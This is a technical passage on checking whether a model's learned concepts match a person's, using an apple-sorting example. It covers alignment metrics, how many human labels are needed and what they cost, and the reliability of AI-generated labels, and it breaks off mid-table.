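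A low overall score shows that something is wrong, but the row scores can be low for the wrong value. Suppose value 1 is the brown-patch value b + r and value 2 is the russeted area r alone. The bruised area is then value 1 minus value 2. Without rescaling or a penalty, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so value 1 scores 1 even though it mixes two concepts. Value 2 measures only russeting, but it scores 0 because it is also used to subtract the russeting from value 1. A packing house that trusted the row scores would label the brown-patch value "bruised" on its screen.

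The straight line can also fit an aligned value poorly. A value that grows tenfold with every extra square centimetre of bruising meets both conditions for alignment, but for bruises of 0 to 4 cm² a straight line explains only 58% of the variation in size. The formula may then use other machine values to make up for the poor fit, which spreads out their rows and lowers their scores too. Marconato and colleagues give as the main drawback of linear DCI that an aligned model can get a low score, even though a high score implies alignment.

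Yes-or-no labels make this worse. Even if the sorter's value equalled the bruised area exactly, a straight line would explain only half the variation in the grower's ticks for the same five sizes, because the ticks go from 0 to 1 at the first bruise and stay at 1 as the area grows.

### Changing one concept at a time

Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure the two conditions separately. For D1 they suggest the interventional robustness score, which Raphael Suter and colleagues introduced in 2019. It holds one concept fixed, forces the others to new values and records the largest change in the machine value. It averages this change over the possible settings of the fixed concept, divides by the largest change possible when nothing is fixed, and subtracts the result from 1.

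For the brown-patch value b + r, suppose every combination of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cm² bruise and a 0 or 3 cm² russet patch is equally common. Among apples with a 2 cm² bruise, the average value is 3.5. Forcing the russeted area to 0 or 3 changes the value to 2 or 5, which is 1.5 from the average, and this movement is the same for every other bruise size. With nothing fixed, the average is also 3.5 and the value can range from 0 to 7, so the largest movement is 3.5. The score for bruising is therefore 1 − 1.5/3.5, or about 0.57. Fixing russeting instead would give a score of about 0.43, so the value follows bruising more closely, though it also varies with russeting.

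The squared value and the hump-shaped value both score 1, since russeting doesn't affect either. To tell them apart, the researcher has to test D2. Marconato and colleagues suggest changing one concept while leaving the rest alone, and recording the size of the change and the distance the machine values move. After many such changes, the researcher calculates Spearman's correlation between the two sets of distances. Distances still work when the machine uses several numbers for one concept.

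This version is stricter than D2. For the hump-shaped value and the five bruise sizes, the correlation is about −0.05, so the test detects the fault. But the squared value scores only 0.83, although it never falls as the bruise grows, because a smaller change in bruise size can change the value more. Growth from 3 to 4 cm² changes it more than growth from 0 to 2 cm². Where a single number represents the concept, ranking the value directly against bruise size fits the definition better, and gives 1 for the squared value.

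Both measurements need inputs in which one concept changes alone, and ordinary labelled photographs rarely provide them. Suppose apples picked late are redder and more bruised, and one of the sorter's values follows only redness. That value will correlate with the "bruised" labels in the packing house's photographs, and no calculation using only the value and the labels can show that it doesn't track bruising. To test this, the packing house could photograph some apples, drop them, wait for the bruises to darken and photograph them again. The redness value would hardly change between the two pictures.

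No similar procedure can add russeting to a finished apple. The researcher could look for pairs of photographs whose labels differ in only one concept, but the apples might also differ in ways that nobody labelled. Such pairs may also be hard to find, because ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, many of which may never occur. A program that draws artificial apples can change any setting on its own. However, its settings are generative factors, so the grower would still have to confirm that changing one of them changes only what she means by "bruised".

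Other measures of D1 need only labelled examples. For example, the mutual information gap measures how much more information the most informative machine value gives about a concept than the second most informative one. It works for curved relations, but it penalises harmless duplicates. If the sorter stores bruising as both b² and 5b, both values are equally informative, so the gap is zero.

### Finding the match and the conversion together

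Fokkema and colleagues combine matching with regression and allow for curved relations. Once earlier training has separated the underlying variables, their method finds which machine value corresponds to which concept and how to convert one into the other.

The method first expands each machine value z into a list of p features. With the two features z and √z, for example, it can convert the squared value back into the bruised area, since the square root of b² is b. In practice the features might be splines, which are short curves joined end to end. For each concept, the method then predicts the labels h from the features of all the machine values by minimising

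(1/n) Σ (h − Σ_j φ(z_j)·β_j)² + λ√p Σ_j ‖β_j‖

Here n is the number of labelled examples, φ(z_j) is the list of features for machine value j, and β_j is the matching list of coefficients. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty called the Group Lasso, where ‖β_j‖ is the size of β_j (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients). The penalty acts on all of a value's coefficients together, so it drops all the features of an unhelpful value at once. λ sets the penalty's strength.

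The sizes ‖β_j‖ are then the scores in a one-to-one matching, and the coefficients of the matched value give the conversion. If the value matched to "bruised" is b², the screen can show its square root. A version based on kernels, which measure how similar two values are, does not require choosing a list of features.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the feature version finds the correct pairing with high probability, given enough labels. The proof requires correlations below about 0.07 between the features of different machine values. In a packing house, the correlation between redness and bruising could easily exceed that. In tests on simulated data, the method still made few mistakes when the correlations were much higher.

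They also tested it on computer-generated pictures of objects in different positions and lighting. With 100 labelled images and one of the trained models they studied, matching by Spearman correlation paired 17% of the variables wrongly, while the spline version got 1% wrong. A neural network trained to predict each variable made no errors but needed roughly a hundred times as much computing.

The conversions were much less accurate than the pairings. With 100 labels, the spline version explained about 40% of the variation in the true quantities; with 10,000, it explained 55%. A sorter could show the right word next to a number that poorly reflects the bruise's size. The labels in this test came from the program that drew the pictures, so they had no human errors or differences in meaning.

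### Concepts that come in groups or affect one another

The measures described so far work best when each concept can change separately. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues wrote that none of the existing metrics suited concepts that cannot change separately, and left developing better ones to future work.

Heating the iron bar, for example, also changes its colour, so the machine's colour value changes along with its temperature value. A robustness test that didn't hold the colour fixed by other means, such as paint, would show a leak from temperature into colour, even though the machine had recorded the bar correctly.

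Groups of variables cause a different problem. If the sorter stores a bruise's position in polar coordinates, predicting either of the grower's coordinates requires both of the sorter's values. Linear DCI would give both rows low scores, even though the pair as a whole is aligned with the grower's pair. Adding up the coefficients within each group would help only if the researcher already knew the groups, and a linear model would still fit these curved relations poorly.

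The method of Fokkema and colleagues addresses part of this problem. It allows the underlying variables to influence one another, although the limit on correlations still applies to the proof. An extension lets a concept depend on a group of machine values, and the penalty keeps or removes the group's coefficients together. In the test with computer-generated pictures, one model stored each scene as 32 numbers. The method was told which numbers belonged together, and it matched these groups to properties such as position and rotation. The output shows which group predicts a concept and how, but a person may still be unable to follow the conversion from the group's values to the concept.

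## How many labels are needed and what they cost

The packing house can run the sorter on its whole archive overnight, but the grower has to look at each photograph herself. How many she has to label depends heavily on how the sorter stores her concepts, which nobody knows before she starts.

### Aligned and scrambled concepts

Suppose the grower has three yes-or-no concepts, "red", "bruised" and "russeted". These can combine in eight ways, and the sorter might give each combination an arbitrary code, such as 5 for "red and bruised" and 2 for "red, bruised and russeted". Learning what 5 means wouldn't help a researcher work out what 2 means, so they would need a labelled apple for practically every combination. With ℓ concepts there are 2^ℓ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten concepts.

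Marconato and colleagues use this argument to show how hard it can be to explain an unaligned model. They want the translation from the model's values to the person's concepts to be invertible, so that an explanation can always be traced back to the model without loss. Learning such a translation for an unaligned model may take up to 2^ℓ examples, where ℓ is the number of concepts. If the model is aligned, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because the researcher can change one concept at a time and see which value changes. Ten concepts then take about ten changes.

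The scrambled case can require even more labels with real photographs, because the combinations arrive at random. If all 1,024 were equally common, the grower would have to label about 7,700 photographs on average to see every combination. 2^ℓ is a worst case, though. If the sorter merely mixed the ten concepts by a linear formula, it would still be unaligned, but eleven suitable photographs with perfect labels would be enough to translate it by working out the ten coefficients and the constant for each concept.

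The aligned case doesn't strictly require interventions either. If each concept applied to half of the apples, independently of the others, a dozen randomly chosen photographs with perfect labels would usually be enough to match ten aligned values to ten concepts. In practice, labels contain errors and concepts tend to occur together, so the matching takes more photographs.

### A guarantee for noisy labels

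Fokkema and colleagues prove how many labelled examples are enough for their method, which uses the Group Lasso to match values and concepts. It is enough to have

n ≥ 64c²σ² [p + √(8p·ln(d/δ)) + 8·ln(d/δ)] / E², where c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | labelled examples, each with a label for every concept | to be calculated |
| d | number of concepts, and of machine values to match with them | 10 |
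| p | number of features computed from each machine value (1 for a straight line) | 1 |
| σ | standard deviation of the random noise in a label | 0.1 |
| E | largest acceptable error in the coefficients | 0.5 |
| δ | accepted risk that the method fails for at least one concept | 0.05 |
| a | a number above 1 that limits the correlation between different machine values to 1/(14a) | 4 |

In this example, c is about 2.14 and the term in square brackets is about 49.9, so n is about 590. Each photograph needs a label for each of the ten concepts, so the grower would have to give about 5,900 answers.

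The number of concepts has little effect on n because it appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 concepts, 820 photographs would be enough, though each would need 100 answers. Noise matters far more. For a correct pairing, E must be no more than half the size of the true coefficient, so E = 0.5 assumes that a label rises or falls by at least 1 when the machine value changes by one standard deviation. With a noise level σ of 0.1, the machine value would then explain about 99% of the variation in the labels. If it explained only half, σ would be 1 and the bound would rise a hundredfold, to about 59,000 photographs.

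The researcher can relax the limit on correlation between machine values by choosing a smaller a, but the number of labels then rises steeply.

| a | Highest correlation allowed | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 240 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 590 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 2,500 |
| 1.1 | 0.065 | 159,000 |

This limit applies to the photographs the researcher actually uses. In 590 randomly chosen photographs, two unrelated values will typically have a correlation of about 0.04 by chance, more than the 0.018 allowed. The packing house can reduce the problem by computing the sorter's values for its whole archive, then asking the grower to label a selection in which those values are nearly uncorrelated. But if almost every red apple is also bruised, the packing house may not find enough suitable photographs.

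### How many labels the experiments needed

The bound is deliberately conservative, and Fokkema and colleagues often needed far fewer labels in their tests. In one test, they compared two existing methods for learning a representation, DMS-VAE and iVAE, on simulated data with ten underlying variables, and matched the learned values to the true variables. The table shows the average share of values that they matched to the wrong variable.

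| Representation and type of conversion | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, straight line | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE, straight line | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| iVAE, spline | 77% | 61% | 32% | 12% | 0% |

Twenty labelled examples were enough to pair DMS-VAE's values with the true variables, while iVAE still had a fifth of its pairings wrong after a hundred. With 10,000 labels, straight lines explained 77% of the variation in the true variables for DMS-VAE but only 28% for iVAE, so iVAE's values followed the variables much less closely to begin with. When labels were scarce, the more flexible spline made more mistakes than the straight line because it has more coefficients to estimate.

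These labels came from the simulation and contained no human errors, so a packing house should expect to need more. It can partly check whether it has enough by splitting the grower's labels in two and matching the concepts separately on each half. It needs more labels if the two halves give different pairings. Agreement shows only that the pairing is stable, because redness and bruising occurring together could produce the same wrong pairing in both halves.

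### Choosing which images people label

Each crowd-worker label is cheap, but the total cost can still be high. Oikarinen and colleagues, who measured the 13% error rate among Mechanical Turk workers, also calculated the cost of checking one unit's name. They paid $0.06 for a task with 15 images, or $0.004 per rating. The worker received $0.05 of that, or roughly $12 an hour at about 15 seconds per task, and the platform took the rest.

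The usual check has people look only at the images that activate a unit most strongly. It costs a few cents but measures only recall. Measuring the correlation between the unit's activations and the concept across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600 for one unit and one proposed name, with three people labeling every image.

Labelling a small random sample doesn't work well because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it. Every correct label is then "no", so the correlation is undefined.

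Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which picks the most informative images and then corrects for the bias this introduces. The correlation between a unit's activations and the labels is the average of ā(x)·c̄(x) over all images, where ā(x) is the unit's activation on image x after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and c̄(x) is the label rescaled in the same way.

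For example, suppose 2 apples out of 100 have hail damage, and a machine value is 1 for those two and 0 for the rest. The rescaled product is 49 for each damaged apple and about 0.02 for each of the others. The products add up to 100, so their average, which is the correlation, is a perfect 1. The two damaged apples contribute 98 of that 100, but a random sample of ten photographs would miss both of them 81% of the time.

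The best rule is to choose each image with a probability proportional to the size of its product:

q(x) ∝ |ā(x)·c̄(x)|

The researcher then multiplies each sampled product by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of choosing that image under ordinary random sampling. In the hail example, each damaged apple has p = 0.01 and q = 0.49, so its product becomes 49 × 0.01/0.49, or 1. The corrected product for each undamaged apple is also 1. Any single photograph is therefore enough to get the right answer, as long as the averages and standard deviations used for rescaling are known. In real studies, the researcher has to estimate the labels' average and standard deviation, using the same correction.

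The rule requires the labels that it is meant to save people from collecting, so Oikarinen and colleagues replaced them with guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. They used the guesses to choose which images workers would label, while giving every image some chance of being chosen. This method needed roughly one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach about the same accuracy.

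### What the money bought

Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods of naming units on 100 units from each of two image networks, which gave 1,000 pairs of a unit and a name. Checking each pair with 90 images and two workers per image cost $0.72, for a total of $720.

They estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without their improvements, instead of $720. By their estimate, importance sampling cut the cost by a factor of 30 and their Bayesian way of combining ratings cut it by another factor of 5, for a total factor of 150. Labelling every image three times for all 1,000 pairs would have cost $600,000.

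The price rose to $2.16 per pair in the revised study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which used 180 images and three workers per image.

| Approach | Cost per pair | Cost of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| three ratings of all 50,000 images | $600 | $600,000 |
| estimated cost of the first study's accuracy without its improvements | $108 | $108,000 |
| first version of the study | $0.72 | $720 |
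| revised version | $2.16 | $2,160 |

Expected errors are larger in the revised version than in the first, despite the bigger budget. Its estimated correlations should be off by about 25% on average using human ratings alone, or 20% if the Bayesian calculation also uses SigLIP's predictions. The corresponding figures in the first version were 16% and 12%. These estimates come from small pilot tests, with five units in the first version and ten in the second, so the first five units may have been easier. A packing house that budgets from a pilot with one or two easy concepts could also underestimate its errors.

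The savings also depend on how accurately the guiding model detects the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* groups units by SigLIP's accuracy in detecting their concepts, then compares the average error of correlations estimated from 180 images.

| SigLIP's accuracy on the concept (AUC) | Error with random images | Error with guided images |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 41% | 35% |
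| 0.8 to 0.95 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 68% | 9% |

SigLIP's guidance helped greatly with concepts it detected well and hardly at all with those it could barely detect. A general model might recognise apples easily but not reliably distinguish bruises from russeting, so the packing house's saving might be much less than a factor of 30. The packing house could instead select photographs without a guiding model, favouring those on which the sorter's value is unusually high or low. In simulations, this was less accurate than using SigLIP but much better than choosing at random.

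Even the larger budget didn't settle every comparison. Linear Explanations, which tries to describe a unit's whole range of activations, came first in both versions of the study, but with human ratings alone, the revised version found no statistically significant difference between it and the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, on either network. Human ratings alone were the most accurate option only above about 1,000 ratings per pair, or $4. Between about 100 and 1,000 ratings, combining them with SigLIP's guesses was better, and below about 100, using SigLIP alone was better.

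### Checking a name that is already in use

If the sorter already has a value called "bruised" and a cut-off for showing the word, the packing house may only want to know how often the word is wrong. Checking this takes fewer labels. The grower checks n randomly chosen photographs. If she finds no mismatches, then by the rule of three she can be about 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 photographs.

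If the sorter were wrong on 1% of apples, the chance of it getting 300 in a row right would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If it were wrong more often, the chance would be even lower. At five seconds per photograph, the check would take the grower 25 minutes.

The photographs must be a random sample of the apples that the sorter will handle, and must not include any that the researcher used to choose the value or the cut-off. If the grower ticks the wrong box on 2% of photographs, even a perfect sorter will almost always have at least one apparent mismatch in 300. She should therefore recheck each mismatch and count only those she confirms. One confirmed mismatch in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. This check won't catch an apple that she and the sorter both got wrong because of a shadow, since their answers agree.

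A low overall mismatch rate can hide a serious fault in a rare group. Suppose hail damages one apple in 200 and the sorter never detects it. A random sample of 300 apples has a 22% chance of containing no damaged ones, in which case the sorter would pass the check for "hail damage" without a mismatch. If 2% of the apples are russeted, the sample will contain about six russets, and six correct answers can rule out only a mismatch rate above about 39% for russets. To lower that limit to 1%, the grower would have to check 300 russets. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 15,000 photographs, so photographing a crate of russets would be much cheaper.

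### Paying for better judgement

Crowd-workers can label images of lizards for $0.004 each, but they can't label skin lesions as a dermatologist would. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their study may favour simple names over ones that require specialist knowledge, and suggest hiring experts for specialised subjects. More ratings from the same workers would not solve this, because people who don't know what a "plaque" is can't reliably identify one, however many of them vote.

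More careful annotators can also be worth paying for when the subject is ordinary. In the pilot test for *Beyond Top Activations*, the crowd workers' agreement was 0.395 on Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two people. Three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the same ten units and reached 0.774. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability rises as more ratings are averaged, about five workers would match the reliability of one researcher if the workers' errors were independent. Five ratings cost two cents, so the crowd may still be the better buy for concepts that anyone can recognise.

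Expert labels cost more than crowd labels mainly because experts charge more for their time. If a dermatologist charged $150 an hour and took 30 seconds to check one photograph for SkinCon's 48 terms (both figures are assumed for illustration), each photograph would cost $1.25, about 300 times as much as one crowd rating. The 590 photographs in the earlier calculation would cost about $740, and all 3,886 in SkinCon about $4,900. But the dermatologist would judge 48 concepts in each photograph, so each judgment would cost about 2.6 cents, six to seven times the crowd rate. A second independent opinion would double the total cost. A dermatologist checking 48 terms in 30 seconds could also easily miss some.

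### Making the most of one person's answers

If the aim is to match a particular reader's concepts, labels bought from other people can't replace hers, so her patience limits how many can be collected. Marconato and colleagues suggest adjusting a generally trained model with a few of her labels, asking her only about the concepts that match least well, or alternating between these two approaches.

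If the packing house's archive records the area of every bruise, from 0 to 4 cm², the grower can adjust the cut-off for "bruised" by answering a few questions. She first sees an apple with a 2 cm² mark. The next apple has a 1 cm² mark if she calls the first one bruised, and a 3 cm² mark if she doesn't. Each answer halves the remaining range, so six answers would locate her cut-off to within about 0.06 cm². An early mistake would send the search into the wrong half, so it would be sensible to repeat a few questions.

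A person can also give more information per answer by judging a concept's definition instead of individual examples. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a system that uses such judgments. Lage and Doshi-Velez applied it to the records of 9,802 patients with depression, which contained 989 codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. The system used concepts such as "anxiety" to predict whether a patient would receive an atypical antipsychotic (a newer type of antipsychotic drug) within a year of their first antidepressant.

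The system defines each concept as a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if those codes appear often enough in their record. The user starts the list with one or more obvious codes, such as "generalised anxiety". The system then proposes others one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each. For each proposal, it finds the codes that would most improve its predictions and picks the one the user seems most likely to accept, based on the user's earlier answers about codes that tend to appear in the same patients' records. One answer about the sedative lorazepam affects the label of every patient who has taken it.

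Lage and Doshi-Velez first tested the system with simulated users who accepted every code that belonged to a predefined concept. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts agreed with the predefined ones about 81% of the time. The best competing method reached 71% with the same number of interactions. Methods that used the ten interactions to label individual patients reached 55% and 63%. On a second task, which used words from restaurant reviews, the system again reached 81%, compared with 74% for the best competitor.

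Real users are less predictable than simulated ones. In a live test, a practising psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous", but hesitated over codes that were related to a concept without clearly belonging to it, such as type 2 diabetes for "overweight". The final list for "overweight" included diabetes codes and a diabetes drug, so a thin patient with diabetes could count as overweight. Because the system favours codes that improve its predictions, it may lead users to stretch their concepts in this way. The test involved one psychiatrist and three concepts, and it didn't measure how well the results matched what the psychiatrist meant by them.

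The method also relies on inputs that already have names, such as "lorazepam", which a psychiatrist can judge as belonging under "anxiety" or not. A single pixel in a photograph of an apple has no such name, so an apple grower can't decide whether it belongs under "bruised". For photographs, annotators would have to judge whole images or outlined regions instead, and each answer would provide less information.

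### Deciding what to ask about

Marconato and colleagues cite Lage and Doshi-Velez, and a 2023 successor by Chauhan and colleagues, for the idea of requesting labels only where alignment is poor. But to find the concepts that match the grower's least well, the packing house must first estimate how well each one matches, and that estimate would normally come from her labels. Marconato and colleagues call estimating alignment without a full set of labels an open question.

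A small pilot gives a rough estimate. If the grower labels 20 photographs for each of ten concepts, she gives 200 answers. This would probably reveal a concept on which the sorter agrees with her only 60% of the time, but it would be much less reliable for smaller differences. If the true agreement is 90% for one concept and 80% for another, about a quarter of such pilots will fail to show that the second is worse.

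The sorter's own uncertainty can help decide which concepts to correct, but it can't replace the grower's labels because it doesn't reveal confident misunderstandings. Park and colleagues found that correcting the least certain concepts first repaired more predictions than correcting concepts at random. But a sorter that learned from inspectors who ticked "bruised" for russets may be completely certain about every russet. Comparing its answers with the archive wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the old labels contain the same mistake. Only the grower would disagree, and she would never see the russets if the system asked her only about uncertain cases.

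The packing house therefore has to use some of her labels on photographs chosen regardless of how difficult they are for the sorter. It could start with a few random photographs for every concept, use most of the remaining labels on the concepts where the sorter seems to do worst, and keep a separate random sample for the final check. Photographs chosen for their difficulty would make the sorter look worse than it is on an ordinary day's apples, so they are unsuitable for that check unless the researcher corrects for the selection, as in importance sampling.

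## Labels made by AI models in place of human ones

A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, could label the packing house's whole archive of photographs while the grower works through one batch. Researchers use these models, and text-only language models, in three ways. A model can label examples in place of a person (as an annotator), score how well a name fits a machine concept (as a judge), or provide initial guesses (a prior) that a few human labels then correct.

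### Models as annotators and judges

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs used a model as annotator to train Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck. To build the list of concepts, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a Mistral language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags, such as "fishing-techniques". This produced 14 million different tags. The company grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left just over 33,000 concepts. It then trained another model to apply these concepts to new text.

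At 30 seconds per passage, people would have needed about 370,000 hours to tag the same material, or roughly 180 years of full-time work.

The Mistral model wrote the tags, scored the clusters for coherence and named them. Madsen and colleagues chose it because it was the smallest model they tried that reliably followed the required format. Reliability mattered because a 1% failure rate across 44 million passages would spoil 440,000 of them. But following the format is not evidence that the tags mean what a reader would take them to mean.

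They also had a language model rate 21.3 million pairs of a tag and a passage for relevance, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.62, and 97.5% of the ratings were at least 2. The researchers counted these as successes because the tag was at least minimally present.

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) interpreted two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, by sorting each model's activations into 8,192 neighbourhoods per layer. They had a third model, Qwen2.5-VL, name a random 1,000 of these neighbourhoods from the 25 examples that best fitted each one. To test whether the neighbourhoods influenced the models' output, they pushed activations towards the centre of one and had a model score the effect.

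Names based only on the best-fitting examples have the same weakness as checks that measure only recall, because nobody looks at the weaker cases. Qwen2.5-VL also belongs to the same series as one of the two models it helped interpret, so the two may share some tendencies.

### When two models agree and the reader doesn't

Suppose an apple grower wants to know whether a sorting model's concept of "bruised" matches her own. If a vision-language model supplies the labels, the comparison shows only whether the two models agree. If both count any brown patch as a bruise, they will label every russet apple as bruised because its skin is naturally brown, and the grower will disagree. Labelling a million more photographs this way would only measure the agreement between the models more precisely.

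The objection is even stronger when the model being checked was trained on labels from the same source. Some bottleneck models get their concept labels from a vision-language model during training. Comparing their concepts with the vision-language model's labels shows how well they learned those labels, but not whether the labels were right.

It is also unclear whose concept a machine label records. A vision-language model learns "bruised" from pictures and text by many people, including fruit inspectors and people who have never handled a russet. Its labels may blend their usage into a standard that none of them holds. A more exact prompt, such as "count marks from knocks but not russeting", could help, but the packing house would have to know that the distinction mattered and check that the model applied it.

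Madsen and colleagues also point out that their later steps can merge duplicate tags but can't recover a concept the tagging model never produced. Lists written by language models can contain useless entries too. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that published concept lists for bird photographs included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse", and "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show.

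Madsen and colleagues accept the main objection, which is that a language model's rating of a label as coherent doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise the concept, so they tested this in a separate study with people.

### What measured agreement shows

The best reply is that human labels often come from crowd-workers rather than the grower. Crowd-workers may not share her concept either, and they were wrong about 13% of the time even on clear concepts such as "lizard". A 2023 study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than crowd-workers. Models are also far cheaper. Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to prepare all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for SigLIP, and could reuse the result for every unit and name. Human labels would have cost about $600 per unit and name.

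This reply depends on how closely the machine labels match people's. Madsen and colleagues had three people rate the tags on 50 passages. Their ratings followed the judge's but were about 0.4 points higher, so the judge seems slightly strict on average, but that average can hide larger disagreements about individual tags. Kachko and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.747 between human and machine scores, which means a linear fit accounts for about 56% of the variation in the human scores. Those scores rated the effects of changing a model's activations, so the result doesn't show how well the judge would label bruises.

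Other evidence is much weaker. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label each IMDB film review and Yelp business review with a one-word main concept, such as "plot". Seven people rated the accuracy of ten labels from each collection on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.31 for Yelp and 3.81 for IMDB, and the researchers report that 100% of the Yelp ratings and 70% of the IMDB ratings were above 3.

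Ten labels are weak evidence about the quality of the labels across 50,000 film reviews. Even if all ten Yelp labels were good, up to about 26% of the others could be bad, because at that rate ten random labels would still all be good about 5% of the time (0.74^10). If seven of the ten IMDB labels were good, the 95% range for the whole collection would run from about 35% to 93%. Using seven raters makes the verdict on each of the ten labels more reliable, but provides no information about the labels they didn't see. The raters also judged GPT-4o's word instead of choosing their own, so someone who would have written "pacing" might still accept "plot".

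In a larger comparison in 2025, Debole and colleagues had three models label images that already had reference labels. In the table, precision is the share of a model's labels that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of reference labels that the model found. Both are averaged over the concepts.

| Images | CLIP (precision / recall) | Grounding DINO | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|---|
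| Shapes3D, computer-drawn objects | 32% / 30% | 18% / 64% | 13% / 13% |
| CelebA, celebrity faces | 58% / 65% | 56% / 54% | 69% / 67% |
| CUB, birds | 53% / 58% | 97% / 90% | 92% / 66% |

No model was reliable on all three collections. The models did worst on Shapes3D, although its concepts are simple colours, shapes and sizes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial images are too unlike the models' training data. If so, a model that labels ordinary photographs well might still do badly on pictures from a packing house's sorting belt.

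The high scores for birds may overstate LLaVA's accuracy. Its prompt included the species, so the model could have answered from general knowledge without using the photograph. If the reference labels were the species-wide ones that Koh and colleagues introduced, as the 112 attributes suggest, such answers would score well even when they didn't match the photograph. For CelebA, the prompt would also have stated the person's sex, which is a strong clue to whether they have a moustache or wear lipstick.

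These models were small even in 2025, and the researchers didn't test larger ones because of the computing cost, so the results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. They do show that good agreement on one collection doesn't guarantee good agreement on another.

### How SigLIP changed the scores

In their study of unit names, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule and updated each with two workers' answers. They also calculated the scores with every image starting at 1% instead.

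SigLIP's starting probability, which could range from 0.001 to 0.999, can outweigh the workers' answers. With an error rate of 13%, two yes answers raise a probability of 0.001 to only about 0.04, and two no answers lower a probability of 0.999 only to 0.96. Four unanimous answers are needed to overturn either extreme, but most images had two.

Using SigLIP's predictions raised all five methods' scores on both networks. The leading method, Linear Explanations, had the largest increase, with its average correlation on the ViT network rising from 0.151 to 0.238. SigLIP scoring on its own gave 0.297.

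The increase could make the correlations more accurate, because random errors in human labels lower them. In the researchers' pilot test, adding SigLIP's guesses brought the estimates closer to the values calculated from ImageNet's labels. But the pilot used clear concepts that SigLIP may detect unusually well.

The increase could also reflect bias, because the version of Linear Explanations in this study uses SigLIP to choose its names. If SigLIP mislabels beetles as spiders, it may choose "spider" for a unit that responds to beetles, and then supply labels that make "spider" look right. The results don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations. INVERT, which uses ImageNet's own labels instead of SigLIP, improved by about the same proportion on ViT (57%) and by more on ResNet-50 (30%, against 18% for Linear Explanations).

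Linear Explanations also came first when scored on human labels alone, so its lead doesn't depend on SigLIP's guesses. SigLIP had still helped to select the images used for those scores, but the researchers corrected for this, so it should mainly affect the scores' precision.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that the order of the methods stayed stable between SigLIP scoring and the human study, and they take this as evidence that SigLIP scoring is reliable. The order was the same in all three versions on ViT, but it changed on ResNet-50.

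| Method (ResNet-50) | SigLIP only | People and SigLIP | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 (1st) | 0.211 (1st) | 0.178 (1st) |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 (2nd) | 0.182 (2nd) | 0.150 (3rd) |
| INVERT | 0.187 (3rd) | 0.164 (4th) | 0.126 (4th) |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 (4th) | 0.166 (3rd) | 0.158 (2nd) |
| MAIA | 0.140 (5th) | 0.131 (5th) | 0.122 (5th) |

Describe-and-Dissect, which uses language models to write its descriptions, rises from fourth place to second as SigLIP's influence falls. Chance could explain part of this, because Describe-and-Dissect leads CLIP-Dissect by only 0.008 in the human-only scores, and each score has a standard error of 0.013. The SigLIP-only scores also cover all 2,048 units for most methods, compared with 100 in the human study. Even so, a researcher choosing between these two methods would pick a different one using the human scores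 than using SigLIP's scores. The claim of stability holds for first place but not for the whole ranking on ResNet-50.

### Letting people define the concept

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a few human labels to define each concept, rather than just to adjust a model's guesses. The model supplies only a measure of similarity between images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar lists. A person labels some of the images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to similar images.

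For two images with embeddings z_a and z_b, the method measures similarity as

K = α² exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / 2ρ²)

Here ‖z_a − z_b‖ is the distance between the embeddings. The method learns α, which sets the overall scale, and ρ, which sets how far a label's influence reaches. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. An apple far from every labelled one therefore gets an uncertain prediction, and the method can send the grower questions about the concepts with the least certain predictions.

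The researchers tested this with 340 labelled images from each of four collections. The table gives the average F1 score for the concepts. The second column shows the score of the best of three methods that used only a vision-language model's labels.

| Images | Machine labels only | 340 human-labelled images only | 340 human-labelled images and CLIP embeddings | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
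| Shapes3D | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
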